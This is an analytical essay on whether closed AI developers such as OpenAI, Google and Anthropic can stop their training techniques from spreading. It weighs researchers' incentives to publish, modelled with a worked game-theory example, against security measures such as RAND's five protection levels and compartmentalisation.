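# Whether closed AI developers can prevent their techniques from spreading to other researchers

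## What a technique is and how it leaves a laboratory

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build most of the world's leading AI models, and they no longer fully explain how. Customers can pay to use these models over the internet, but they cannot download the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A closed developer is a company that withholds both the weights of its best models and the methods used to build them.

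People disagree about how long this secrecy can last. Some argue that closed developers depend on researchers who want to take part in open science and will sooner or later publish, talk or leave. But companies in many industries keep trade secrets, and some security specialists think AI companies could too if they accepted the trade-offs. Researchers' ideals may hardly matter, because methods get out anyway when employees change jobs, products reveal clues or rivals have the same idea. Governments also have a stake in this, because a method that makes models cheaper to build does so for anyone who learns it.

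### What counts as a technique

Building a model takes computing power, data, and know-how about using the two together. A technique is a piece of that know-how, a method or design choice that makes AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, calls this an "algorithmic insight". The term covers both the idea and the code that carries it out, so a new way of cleaning data counts. It excludes weights, raw data and computing power. It also excludes textbook knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for adjusting weights during training), unless a company has built that knowledge into something of its own.

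Techniques apply at different stages of a model's life. Some change the main training run. The "Chinchilla" result, for example, showed that for a fixed amount of compute (the calculation spent on training), developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Others apply after that run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. The rest make a finished model cheaper or better to run. Quantisation, for instance, stores the weights at lower precision so that they take up less memory.

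Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterward, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Someone who examines the weights can sometimes also work out part of how the developer made them.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes each technique as a "compute multiplier". With a 2x multiplier, a developer gets for $5 million the performance that used to cost $10 million. By his rough estimate, every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of 2x, and very occasionally finds one of 10x.

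These gains can be compared with the progress of the whole field. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that pace, a 1.2x technique is worth about two months of the field's ordinary progress, a 2x technique eight months, and a 10x technique a little over two years. Ten separate 1.2x techniques, if their gains multiplied cleanly, would be worth about 21 months. Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain each year would cut each of these times by a quarter. This is a rough calculation, and it assumes that rivals have everything else the developer has. Still, it suggests that a closed developer's lead may depend more on many small secrets than on one large one.

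### Why some techniques are harder to keep than others

RAND researchers describe a technique by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard the technique is to protect, and transferability and shelf life affect how much an outsider would gain from it.

The Chinchilla result is small enough to state in one sentence, so if the laboratory behind it had kept it secret, anyone who heard it could still have carried it out in their head. Access would have to extend to everyone who plans a training run, and the medium would be whatever they use to plan, such as slides, budget documents and memory. Observability would depend on what else the company disclosed. A chatbot's answers would not reveal the result, but the company would reveal it by announcing both the size of its model and the amount of text used to train it. Transferability is high because the result applies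 to nearly any large language model. Its shelf life is probably short because any laboratory that can pay for a series of test runs at different sizes could find it too.

A complete training pipeline, the software that takes a model from raw text to finished product, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Nobody can memorise that, so a thief has to copy files, which can leave traces. But many engineers need access to at least part of the pipeline, and it is spread across code repositories, configuration files, internal documents and the habits of the people who maintain it. Outsiders can observe very little of it. It also transfers badly, because its builders fitted it to their own machines. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how followers catch up with leading developers, mentions innovations specific to one firm's mix of models, hardware and software among those that may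 not spread. A stolen copy becomes outdated as the engineers revise the pipeline, though rivals will write their own software to do the same job rather than rediscover the original line by line.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how much information it takes to describe. Their example is the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, whose central idea is compact enough to escape in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Amodei made the same point in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, when he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

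A technique often exists in several forms at once. A training recipe can be code on a server, a document in a shared folder and something its inventors could explain in conversation, and each form needs its own protection. A rival who hears only the explanation learns which direction to take but still has to do the engineering. The dispute depends partly on how much work that leaves, which varies from technique to technique and which RAND's scheme does not measure. The scheme is based mainly on a literature search and the judgement of twenty specialists, so it is a better guide to how techniques could get out than to how often they do.

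### The routes out

Diffusion is the spread of a technique to people outside the organisation that first had it. It can happen in at least eight ways.

- Researchers describe the technique in a paper or at a conference, sometimes with the code attached.
- Staff talk, and researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named both leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting among the pressures that spread AI capabilities.
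- Someone changes employer and takes along tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that papers and code do not fully convey, which non-disclosure agreements do not hold back, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).
- A company makes a model open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights, and outsiders study them for signs of how its makers built it.
- Outsiders examine a product's answers, speed and test scores and reason backwards to the method.
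- A rival uses distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of someone else's; Fortune (2025) reported an allegation by the White House adviser David Sacks that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.
- Spies, criminals or disloyal employees steal the technique, whether by breaking into a network, bribing someone or reading a screen over a shoulder.
- Another laboratory finds the technique without learning it from those who already had it, which is independent discovery.

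A company's management can decide to stop publishing papers and releasing model weights. It has much less control over conversations and job moves, which depend on the choices of many individuals. Selling access to a model exposes its behaviour, which creates some risk that others will infer the techniques behind it or distill the model. Security measures at one laboratory also can't prevent another from having the same idea. When DeepSeek cut the cost of training in late 2024, Amodei predicted that American companies would soon match the savings without copying DeepSeek, because their own costs were already falling along the same trend.

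Distillation doesn't quite fit the list, because it can transfer much of what a model does without revealing how the original developer trained it. If a rival's model performs well after distillation, that is evidence that a capability has spread, but only weak evidence that a technique has.

### Kept from whom, and for how long

Containment means keeping a technique from outsiders, but the term is vague unless one specifies which outsiders and for how long. People who argue about secrecy in AI often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ.

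It is very hard for a developer to keep a technique to itself permanently, if only because others can discover it independently. Even a technique that never leaks may stop being an advantage, because others reach the same performance with a different method. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* accepts that a leading company may stop some of its innovations from spreading, and that this could slow followers substantially. In its mathematical model, followers still catch up in the long run as long as the progress shared by the whole field stays above zero. That result doesn't specify how long catching up takes, and a company or government may care a great deal about what happens before then.

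A developer may get everything it wants from keeping a technique secret for only nine months. OpenAI sought a temporary delay in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to produce deceptive text in bulk. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) came with a technical paper and a much smaller model, but without the full model's weights, the dataset or the training code. The company acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit who could do so at first and to gain time for discussion. By August, it was planning to release the full model within a few months. Most of what OpenAI withheld was a finished product rather than a technique, but the same reasoning applies to techniques.

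A developer may want to keep a technique from one particular rival. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was worried about industrial espionage by China and asked for the American government's help against it. That kind of containment might hold even if techniques passed freely among companies in San Francisco. If China had better spies than the American competitors did, it might also fail even though none of those competitors learned the techniques. RAND's researchers also define protection relative to the attacker. They set out five levels, each matched to an attacker of a given strength, and leave the developer to decide which techniques to protect and from whom.

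### How the field closed

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) described most leading AI developers as fairly open. He wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, and sometimes released the code as well. Staff and interns also carried ideas from one company to another. Bostrom did not think any of these developers were fully open, and he noted that many other companies, especially those working on applications, were more secretive. He treated openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, so a company could publish its science but keep its code private, or the reverse.

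OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in the future. GPT-2 followed within a year. OpenAI's stated worry at that point was misuse, and it still published a paper on the model.

OpenAI had built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published. In early 2023, as commercial rivalry grew, Google told its researchers that they could publish AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google did this partly because it suspected that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. The rule only delayed publication, but Google's laboratory DeepMind later tightened its policy again, as Márquez notes in *A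 Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

OpenAI withheld more in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gives no other details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*, that the main reason was competition, since the company did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He expected safety to become a more important reason as models grew more capable.

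Even that week, OpenAI staff disclosed some details. Sutskever's colleagues told Kahn that they had spent about six months refining GPT-4 after its main training run, and that they had used the model itself to write simulated conversations, which they fed back into its training to make it invent fewer facts. Outsiders also tried to calculate what the report left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined a graph from the report with a formula that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020, and estimated that the training text contained about 28 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The largest dataset that anyone had reported until then held 1.4 trillion.

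## The case that researchers' wish to share defeats secrecy

OpenAI's staff talked about GPT-4 even as the company stopped publishing its methods. Some people think every closed developer will have this problem, because scientists make their names by publishing. On this view, if a company stops its scientists from publishing, they will either share its secrets anyway or leave.

The argument has five steps:

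1. The ablest AI researchers want to publish their work and have other researchers recognise it.
2. Such people are scarce, and they can easily find another employer.
3. A developer that forbids publication will therefore lose them, unless it gives way and lets them publish.
4. Either way the knowledge gets out, in papers if the developer gives way and in people's heads if it doesn't.
5. Researchers in other countries want the same things, so rivalry between governments doesn't change the outcome.

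Bostrom, the DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have each defended parts of this argument. They emphasize different steps, and Liang now doubts the argument's second step.

### What its defenders say

Some programmers write open-source software without pay, partly to show what they can do and so raise their market value. Bostrom judged that the same motive was strong among AI researchers, who prefer employers that let them publish and speak at conferences. He thought it was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, because they "have the most to gain from being able to show off their abilities". A company that wants to hire them therefore has a reason to be open even if it cares nothing for scientific progress, though other reasons could outweigh that one. Bostrom also noted that the company could still patent its work, because a patent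 makes the method public.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he started his own company. He puts the point more strongly in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), saying that a company will have "a hard time hiring a self-respecting scientist" if it forbids its scientists to discuss their work. He explains that research may take twenty years to affect a product, and most of it never will, so scientists need earlier success, which they get from conference papers and citations.

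LeCun thinks publication helps managers too. They find it very hard to judge the long-term value of research, so an award or a few hundred quick citations can alert them to an idea they have overlooked. He also thinks researchers use better methods when they expect outside reviewers to attack their work. He says he has seen ideas in industry laboratories rise through the hierarchy and look amazing because nobody had challenged them. In his view, a secretive company makes more mistakes as well as getting weaker recruits.

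LeCun's own career offers a small piece of evidence. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, talk of restricting publications was among his reasons for leaving Meta. Others were that Meta had drawn his laboratory into the short-term goals of its Llama language models, and that he does not believe language models lead to human-level intelligence. Most researchers are less famous than LeCun and would find it harder to raise money for their own company.

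Liang runs DeepSeek, which publishes its methods and releases its weights. In July 2024, he gave an interview to a Chinese outlet, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had published multi-head latent attention, a change to the transformer that cuts memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design needs. The interviewer asked whether rivals would copy it. Liang answered that closed source gives only temporary protection and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He said that DeepSeek's real protection was its team, whose members build up know-how as they work. He also said that the company lost nothing by publishing, and that technical people get "a great sense of accomplishment" when others follow their innovations.

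He returned to the subject in a talk to potential investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu, which published the text as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), warned that it was produced by speech-recognition software and then tidied by an AI, and that names and numbers might be wrong. But the substance is probably real. An institution with a stake in DeepSeek vouched for the content and the date, according to a digest in China's National Business Daily, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). Liang was also reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round (ChinaTalk, *The DeepSeek Thesis*), which he would have had less reason to do if the transcript were forged.

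In the transcript, Liang tells the investors that DeepSeek has no written rules or performance targets and that a shared vision holds it together. He says that this vision requires open source, and that without it he could not have organised the people. He adds that openness gives employees a sense of achievement and makes the company more cohesive. He intends to release even DeepSeek's strongest model because he sees no benefit in closing it, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations on the Chinese news site ifeng.

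Other parts of the talk weaken the argument. Liang called the stability of his team the one interest he would not give up. According to 虎嗅网's summary, he said that DeepSeek already lost far fewer people than its competitors, but also that the recent fundraising had greatly reduced the risk of departures. So money seems to have helped keep people, even at a company as open as DeepSeek.

Liang also told the investors that the shortage of AI talent was temporary, according to The Low Down's English version of the session, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026). He said that every young industry runs short of people and then trains enough of them within two or three years, giving web developers and airline pilots as examples, and he thought the AI shortage had already eased a good deal. If he is right, researchers will have less power to make employers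 accept their terms. A defender of the argument could reply that Liang was talking about the whole industry, whereas step 2 concerns the few people who come up with important techniques. But Liang doubts that those people are a fixed group. He said in 2024 that the world's top fifty researchers might not be in China but that DeepSeek could perhaps train its own, and multi-head latent attention began as the personal interest of a young researcher on his staff.

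### Ideals and reputation

Researchers may want to publish because they think knowledge should be shared, or because publishing brings recognition and better job offers. LeCun and Liang appeal to both motives, while Bostrom's point about hiring depends only on researchers' concern for their reputation.

The sociologist Robert Merton described the ideal of scientific sharing in 1942. He called it "communism", meaning that findings belong to the scientific community and not to whoever made them. In a passage Bostrom quotes, Merton wrote that a scientist's claim to his own discovery "is limited to that of recognition and esteem". Bostrom adds that later research found very widespread support for this norm among scientists.

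In Merton's account, scientists give up ownership of their findings and get recognition in return. At a university, the belief in shared knowledge and the wish for recognition usually both lead researchers to share their results, because nobody can win recognition for a result that nobody has seen. Inside a company, the two motives can lead to different behaviour. A researcher who mainly wants a reputation might accept a year's delay, publish on a less sensitive subject, or settle for being known as one of the people behind a famous product. Google's 2023 rule on delaying papers would suit that researcher fairly well. Someone who believes that knowledge belongs to everyone would object to all of these.

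If Bostrom is right that young researchers gain most from showing their skill, the wish for a reputation should weaken once a researcher has one. But success need not weaken a researcher's belief in open science, and LeCun still argues for it decades into his career.

Liang said that DeepSeek at first set a high price for one of its models because it feared too much demand, and that the team was unhappy. When he cut the price to a quarter, he said, employees cheered in the company's group chat. A lower price does little for anyone's reputation as a scientist, so the story suggests that some of his staff have ideals. But it is about cheap access to a product rather than the publication of a technique, and Liang told it as a chief executive describing his staff to investors.

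Liang also distinguished DeepSeek from Zhipu, another Chinese developer that releases its models. He thought Zhipu felt forced to release them, while DeepSeek had wanted to from the start. If he was right, a company can be open for commercial reasons unrelated to its researchers' wishes, and its openness is then poor evidence that researchers' wish to share defeats secrecy.

### Why a selfish scientist might share

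Merton's norm is puzzling if scientists are competing. Under what philosophers call the priority rule, the first to publish a discovery gets the credit, so a scientist who shares unfinished work may help a rival publish first. The philosophers of science Michael Strevens and Remco Heesen have used mathematical models to explain why scientists would share such work anyway.

Strevens looked at how sharing affects the odds of winning a race to a discovery. If laboratory A needs 10 months on average to make the discovery and laboratory B needs 20, A will finish first two times in three, under the usual assumption that a laboratory is as likely to succeed in one week as in the next. If the laboratories share what they know and both then work twice as fast, their averages fall to 5 and 10 months. The discovery arrives sooner, but A still wins two times in three, so neither laboratory's chance of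 being first has changed.

This works only if sharing speeds up both sides in the same proportion. If A knows much more than B, B may gain more from the exchange. If B's average also falls to 5 months, for example, A's chance of winning drops from two in three to one in two. A leading AI developer is in much the same position, because its competitors would learn more from it than it would from them.

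Even where sharing helps everyone equally, each scientist would do even better by reading other people's results and hiding their own. Strevens concluded that scientists should be willing to sign a social contract that requires sharing, but that sharing is not in the interest of a scientist who wants as much credit as possible. But Heesen argued in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* that such a scientist will often share without any contract or enforcement.

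In Heesen's model, scientists compete to finish a project with several stages. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it at once or keep it secret and carry on. Publishing earns credit for that stage and any earlier unpublished ones, but it also lets rivals start from the same point. A scientist who keeps the stage secret keeps the head start but risks someone else publishing it first and taking the credit.

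*The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (Heesen 2017), a companion paper containing the proofs, considers the case in which the credit for each stage is proportional to its difficulty. Banerjee and colleagues had already found that immediate sharing by everyone is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no scientist can gain by being the only one to behave differently. Heesen proved that this equilibrium is strict, so anyone who departs from it alone will lose credit, and that the game has no other equilibrium. The result depends on how the credit is divided.

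### A worked example

This example is invented and does not come from Heesen's papers. Two equally fast rival scientists, Anna and Ben, are working on a project with two equally hard stages. The first stage is worth c1 in credit and the second is worth c2, where c1 + c2 = 1. Anna has just finished stage 1. Ben has not, and he will publish it as soon as he does. As in the race between the laboratories, time already spent doesn't make anyone more likely to finish soon.

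If Anna publishes, she collects c1 immediately. Both of them then start on stage 2 with equal chances, so on average she earns

c1 + c2/2.

If she hides her result, she works on stage 2 while Ben is still on stage 1. Half the time she finishes first, publishes everything and collects the full credit of 1. The other half of the time, Ben finishes stage 1 first and takes the credit for it. They then compete for stage 2 on equal terms, and Anna earns c2/2 on average. Her overall average from hiding is

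1/2 + c2/4.

Since c1 equals 1 − c2, publishing is better for her whenever c2, the final stage's share of the credit, is below 2/3. If the two stages carry equal credit, she earns 0.75 by publishing and 0.625 by hiding. If the final stage carries 0.9 of the credit, she earns only 0.55 by publishing and 0.725 by hiding.

Anna's choice also depends on what she expects from Ben. If he too would keep stage 1 secret until he had finished the project, she needs to complete one stage before he completes two. She will do that three times in four, so hiding earns her 0.75 however the credit is divided.

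| Credit for the final stage (c2) | Anna publishes | Anna hides, Ben would publish | Anna hides, Ben would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.75 |

If a rival is secretive, hiding becomes the better choice once c2 passes 1/2, rather than 2/3. So one competitor's secrecy can make secrecy more attractive to the others. Something like this may have happened as AI companies stopped publishing one after another, though they also had other reasons.

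The choice to publish also depends on speed. If Ben would publish and Anna has a chance p of winning any single-stage race against him, she should publish when c2, the final stage's share of the credit, is below 1/(1 + p). If she works three times as fast as he does, p is 3/4 and she should hide her result once c2 exceeds about 0.57. If she is slower and p is 1/4, she should publish until c2 reaches 0.8. Between those two values, a leader does better by hiding and a follower by publishing. A lagging company might therefore publish out of self-interest, whatever its researchers believe.

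### The company's profit and the researcher's credit

Commercial AI looks more like the case where the final stage earns most of the credit. Customers pay for a finished model, and a developer earns little directly from intermediate discoveries. If the best model attracts most of the customers, almost all the reward comes at the end, so the developer has good reason to hide its intermediate results.

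A company can still make some money from ideas it gives away. Bostrom pointed out that copying takes time and effort, so the company that had the idea may have the market to itself for a while even if it publishes everything. It may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, such as a service customers need to use the idea. Doing original research also keeps its staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries.

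Liang's pricing shows how a company can keep the cost of openness low. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, which by his account is about a sixfold profit. 李 and 温 quote him as saying that outside companies can't run DeepSeek's models cheaply enough to undercut that price, so releasing the models does not reduce its revenue. But he added that openness would hurt a company that wanted a hundredfold profit, because an outsider with much higher costs than DeepSeek's could still charge less. He was talking about released models, but the same reasoning applies to publishing a technique that makes models cheaper to run. A developer loses more by publishing if it hopes to earn more from being the only one with the technique.

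Defenders of the argument have a good reply. Companies don't want to publish, but the argument relies on researchers, whose rewards are different. The person who invents a training method can become well known for a paper about it, while a finished product is the work of hundreds of people and most of the profit goes to shareholders. The same discovery might therefore have a c2 of 0.9 for the company and 0.3 for its inventor. In the first version of the example, where the rival would publish, the company does better by hiding the discovery, but the inventor would get 0.85 by publishing it and about 0.58 by hiding it.

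An employer can reduce the conflict, however, by giving researchers shares in the company, so that they also gain from the final product. It can also pay them more, or give them prestige among colleagues who know what they did. Whether these incentives work depends on how much pay researchers will give up for the freedom to publish, which economists have tried to measure.

Heesen's model also assumes that scientists decide for themselves whether to publish, whereas an employee at a closed developer usually needs permission. An employee who is refused permission can accept the decision, break the rules or leave. The model supports step 1, that researchers want to publish, but it does not predict which of these things they will do.

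### Losing people and losing secrets

Steps 3 and 4 contain two different conclusions, that secrecy drives good researchers away and that secrets leak. A closed developer could lose many good researchers without its secrets leaking.

A researcher who leaves a closed developer to build a reputation can do that by publishing new work at her next job. She has little reason to publish her former employer's secrets, which could bring a lawsuit and make other companies wary of hiring her. Leaking them anonymously would earn her no public credit. She may still use what she learned, and her new colleagues may pick it up from her, but that would also happen if she had left for a higher salary. When researchers leave to build a reputation, the old employer loses their future discoveries more than it loses control of its existing ones. Boasting is a partial exception, since people can impress their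 friends in the field by telling them things they are supposed to keep secret.

Idealists are more likely to leak on purpose, because someone who thinks that knowledge belongs to everyone may see nothing wrong in releasing it. But they are also less likely to join a closed developer. Liang said that the first few dozen people at DeepSeek had not been thinking about getting rich, and that they would not have come if they had. Closed companies presumably attract people who mind secrecy less or care more about pay and computing power. The more researchers sort themselves this way, the fewer people inside a closed developer will want to give away its techniques, though the developer will also have fewer people to choose from when it hires.

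LeCun argues that secrecy holds a company back even if nothing leaks. ITPro's *Sam Altman thinks OpenAI has been on the 'wrong side of history'* reports that he told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "when you do research in secret, you fall behind". He expected the rest of the world to choose open source and overtake the secretive companies, and said this was already happening. In his conversation with Manyika, he said that hard problems need the whole scientific community because no single group has a monopoly on good ideas. He suspects that any problem a company can solve in secret was not very difficult.

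Later events have not supported this prediction. In May 2026, more than a year after LeCun said that open developers were overtaking closed ones, Liang told his investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, according to 凤凰网科技. This comparison does not isolate the effect of openness, because Liang also said that DeepSeek was working with a twentieth of the computing power. Openness may well have helped it get as close as it did. But closed developers with far more chips could evidently stay ahead for more than a year without sharing their methods.

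LeCun describes a spectrum from basic research to engineering, and he concedes that a company near the engineering end may have to stop publishing to keep its advantage. Work at that end, such as building training pipelines, depends on details of the company's own systems that would be hard to put in an ordinary paper anyway. His argument is strongest for new scientific ideas, and he thinks AI still needs several. Someone who believes existing methods will be enough, given more computing power and better engineering, has less reason to expect secrecy to fail.

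Companies do sometimes reconsider secrecy. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked whether his company would release weights or publish more research. He wrote that it had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and changing strategy was not the company's highest priority. A competitor's success prompted the question, and nothing in his answer suggests that researchers had threatened to leave.

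### Across borders

LeCun argues most clearly that national rivalry does not weaken the case for openness. "What we're seeing is not a competition between regions", he says in a documentary described in The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun now has his own documentary*; he sees a contest between open research and the proprietary world. In Paris, he called it a "huge mistake" to shut down open-source AI to keep it from other countries. He accepts that a government or company might publish less for geopolitical reasons, but he thinks doing so would slow its own progress.

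Liang's remarks fit step 5 more closely, because they concern what Chinese researchers want. In 2024, he said that China should start contributing to technology after decades of using what others had invented. He described open source as a cultural act that earns respect. As an example of such respect, ChinaTalk reports that Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, admired DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model and used its training setup for his own models. By choosing to publish, the Chinese company passed a technique to an American researcher and gained prestige in both countries.

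An American secret can reach China if an American researcher publishes it or takes it to a less secretive employer, whether or not Chinese researchers want to share their own work. But if their wish to share keeps Chinese laboratories open, those laboratories will publish techniques of their own, and some of these will match what American companies are hiding.

Patriotism could also work against openness. A researcher who publishes to earn respect for China might agree to stop if the government said that secrecy would serve the country better. Liang does not seem to expect this, since by ChinaTalk's reading he assumes throughout the leaked talk that future AI systems will be open. DeepSeek is also a poor test of whether researchers can overcome secrecy, because Liang and his staff agree about publishing. A better test would be a Chinese developer whose managers wanted to keep its techniques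 secret against its researchers' wishes, so the publishing record of China's other laboratories matters as much as DeepSeek's.

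## The case that developers can keep their techniques secret

A researcher's wish to publish matters less if her employer can stop her. Supporters of secrecy argue that past leaks are a poor guide to what AI companies could prevent, because the companies have not tried very hard to prevent them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that the companies guarded their techniques no better than an ordinary start-up guards its software, and that they could do far better.

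### Aschenbrenner's warning

Aschenbrenner expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, within a few years. He estimated that better techniques made the same computing power go about three times further each year. He reasoned that keeping several years of such gains from China could give American companies an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He guessed that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold, so by his estimates a single year of leaked techniques would cancel out the effect of the controls.

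The size of the advantage depends on how much Chinese researchers discover for themselves. At half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage would take two years to build up and a hundredfold one would take four, if Chinese researchers found nothing in the meantime. If they found half of the gains independently, the advantage after two years would be about threefold, which is far less than a hundredfold but still matches his estimate for the chip controls.

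He also thought techniques needed strong protection years before weights did. Companies were running short of internet text to train on, and he thought they were already inventing the methods that would solve this problem, such as new uses of reinforcement learning and of synthetic data (training text that models write). A company can wait to guard its weights until it has a model worth stealing, but by then its rivals may have learned how to build one.

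Aschenbrenner thought the leading companies could protect their most important secrets, although by his account thousands of people had access to them, with almost no background checks and little separation between projects. He also described staff talking at parties in San Francisco and office windows that passers-by could look through. But he argued that probably only a few dozen people at a company need to know how to carry out a given breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea, and that the company could vet those few dozen and monitor them closely.

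His best example is quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical models of the markets. Several people told him that they could wipe out their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their secrets. This is hearsay, but it counts against the idea that a secret can't last if someone could give it away in conversation. Secrecy is easier for trading firms in one respect, because they use their models privately, whereas AI companies sell access to theirs.

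Aschenbrenner predicted that without better security, American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and it is hard to tell whether he was right. Successful spying leaves little public evidence, and the theft he cited, by a Google engineer, happened before he made the prediction. He thought leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive, which it has. But DeepSeek, for example, could have stayed close to the American companies through its own research, other people's papers or distillation. OpenAI also tightened its security during the two years, so his condition that security not improve was not fully met.

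### Five levels of protection

Aschenbrenner left the details of good security to specialists and recommended RAND's earlier work on protecting weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended that work to techniques. They asked twenty specialists to judge how feasible each kind of attack would be for attackers of different strengths, and how well various defences would work. Ten met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately. The list of their specialities has eight entries for security engineering and security leadership and one for AI research, so the group probably knew more about how secrets get out than about how much a laboratory would lose by protecting them.

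The researchers identified 44 ways a technique could be leaked or stolen, from out-of-date software and exposed passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and military seizure. They took 38 from the earlier report on weights and added six, mainly because people can describe a technique aloud or display it on a screen, which makes conversation and observation much more dangerous for techniques than for weights.

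RAND's five security levels are cumulative, so each includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic protections, mostly the same as for weights |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures, sensitive work shared only with teams that need it |
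| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Encryption between compartments, offline networks, two-person access, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's help | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, nobody working in two of the most secret compartments |

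RAND's researchers think AI companies could begin work on the first three security levels today. Many have probably adopted the first two already, since they are ordinary good practice. Staff would start to notice the restrictions at level 3, but defence contractors and other regulated companies already work that way. At levels 4 and 5, the company would have to reorganise its work around security and might need the government's help. Even then, RAND claims only that a level 5 system could "plausibly" defeat most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

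If the specialists are right, a company could make its techniques much harder for criminals and ordinary rivals to steal without adopting military-level security. Protecting them from a determined Chinese intelligence service would require far stronger measures.

### Splitting up what people know

RAND's researchers rely most on compartmentalisation, which means splitting up knowledge so that each person sees only what the job needs. Suppose a company has three secret techniques, one for cleaning data, one for the model's design and one for reinforcement learning. If a separate team holds each technique, a rival that recruits one talkative employee learns only one of them, rather than all three.

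At level 2, compartmentalization can be an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. At level 3, the company lists who may enter each compartment, gives the projects codenames and has people sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each. At level 4, the computers enforce the boundaries, so that even a privileged user in one compartment can't read another's files. That would limit the damage from a foreign government's spy on the staff, who would see only one area.

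The drawback is that these rules can stop researchers from combining ideas, which is often how research advances. In the invented company, a researcher who knew about both the data and the model's design might see that a change to one made a change to the other unnecessary, but the rules would prevent her from knowing about both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem, especially at level 5, where nobody may belong to two of the most secret compartments.

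The top levels would intrude on private life too. At level 4, a company would make staff report certain relationships. It would also review what they publish and post on social media, restrict their trips abroad and search them as they left secure areas. Staff would have to take holidays and rotate duties, because people often discover irregularities when the usual person is away. At level 5, staff could not work on the most sensitive techniques from home, and the company might house them on site.

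Most of the specialists agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the expense. Those with intelligence backgrounds also tended to think soundproofed and shielded rooms were essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money.

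### The trouble with people

The specialists worried most about human contact, especially employees revealing information in casual conversation, at conferences or to someone they had just met. RAND's researchers say technical controls alone cannot deal with this. The specialists also rated former employees as a feasible source for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

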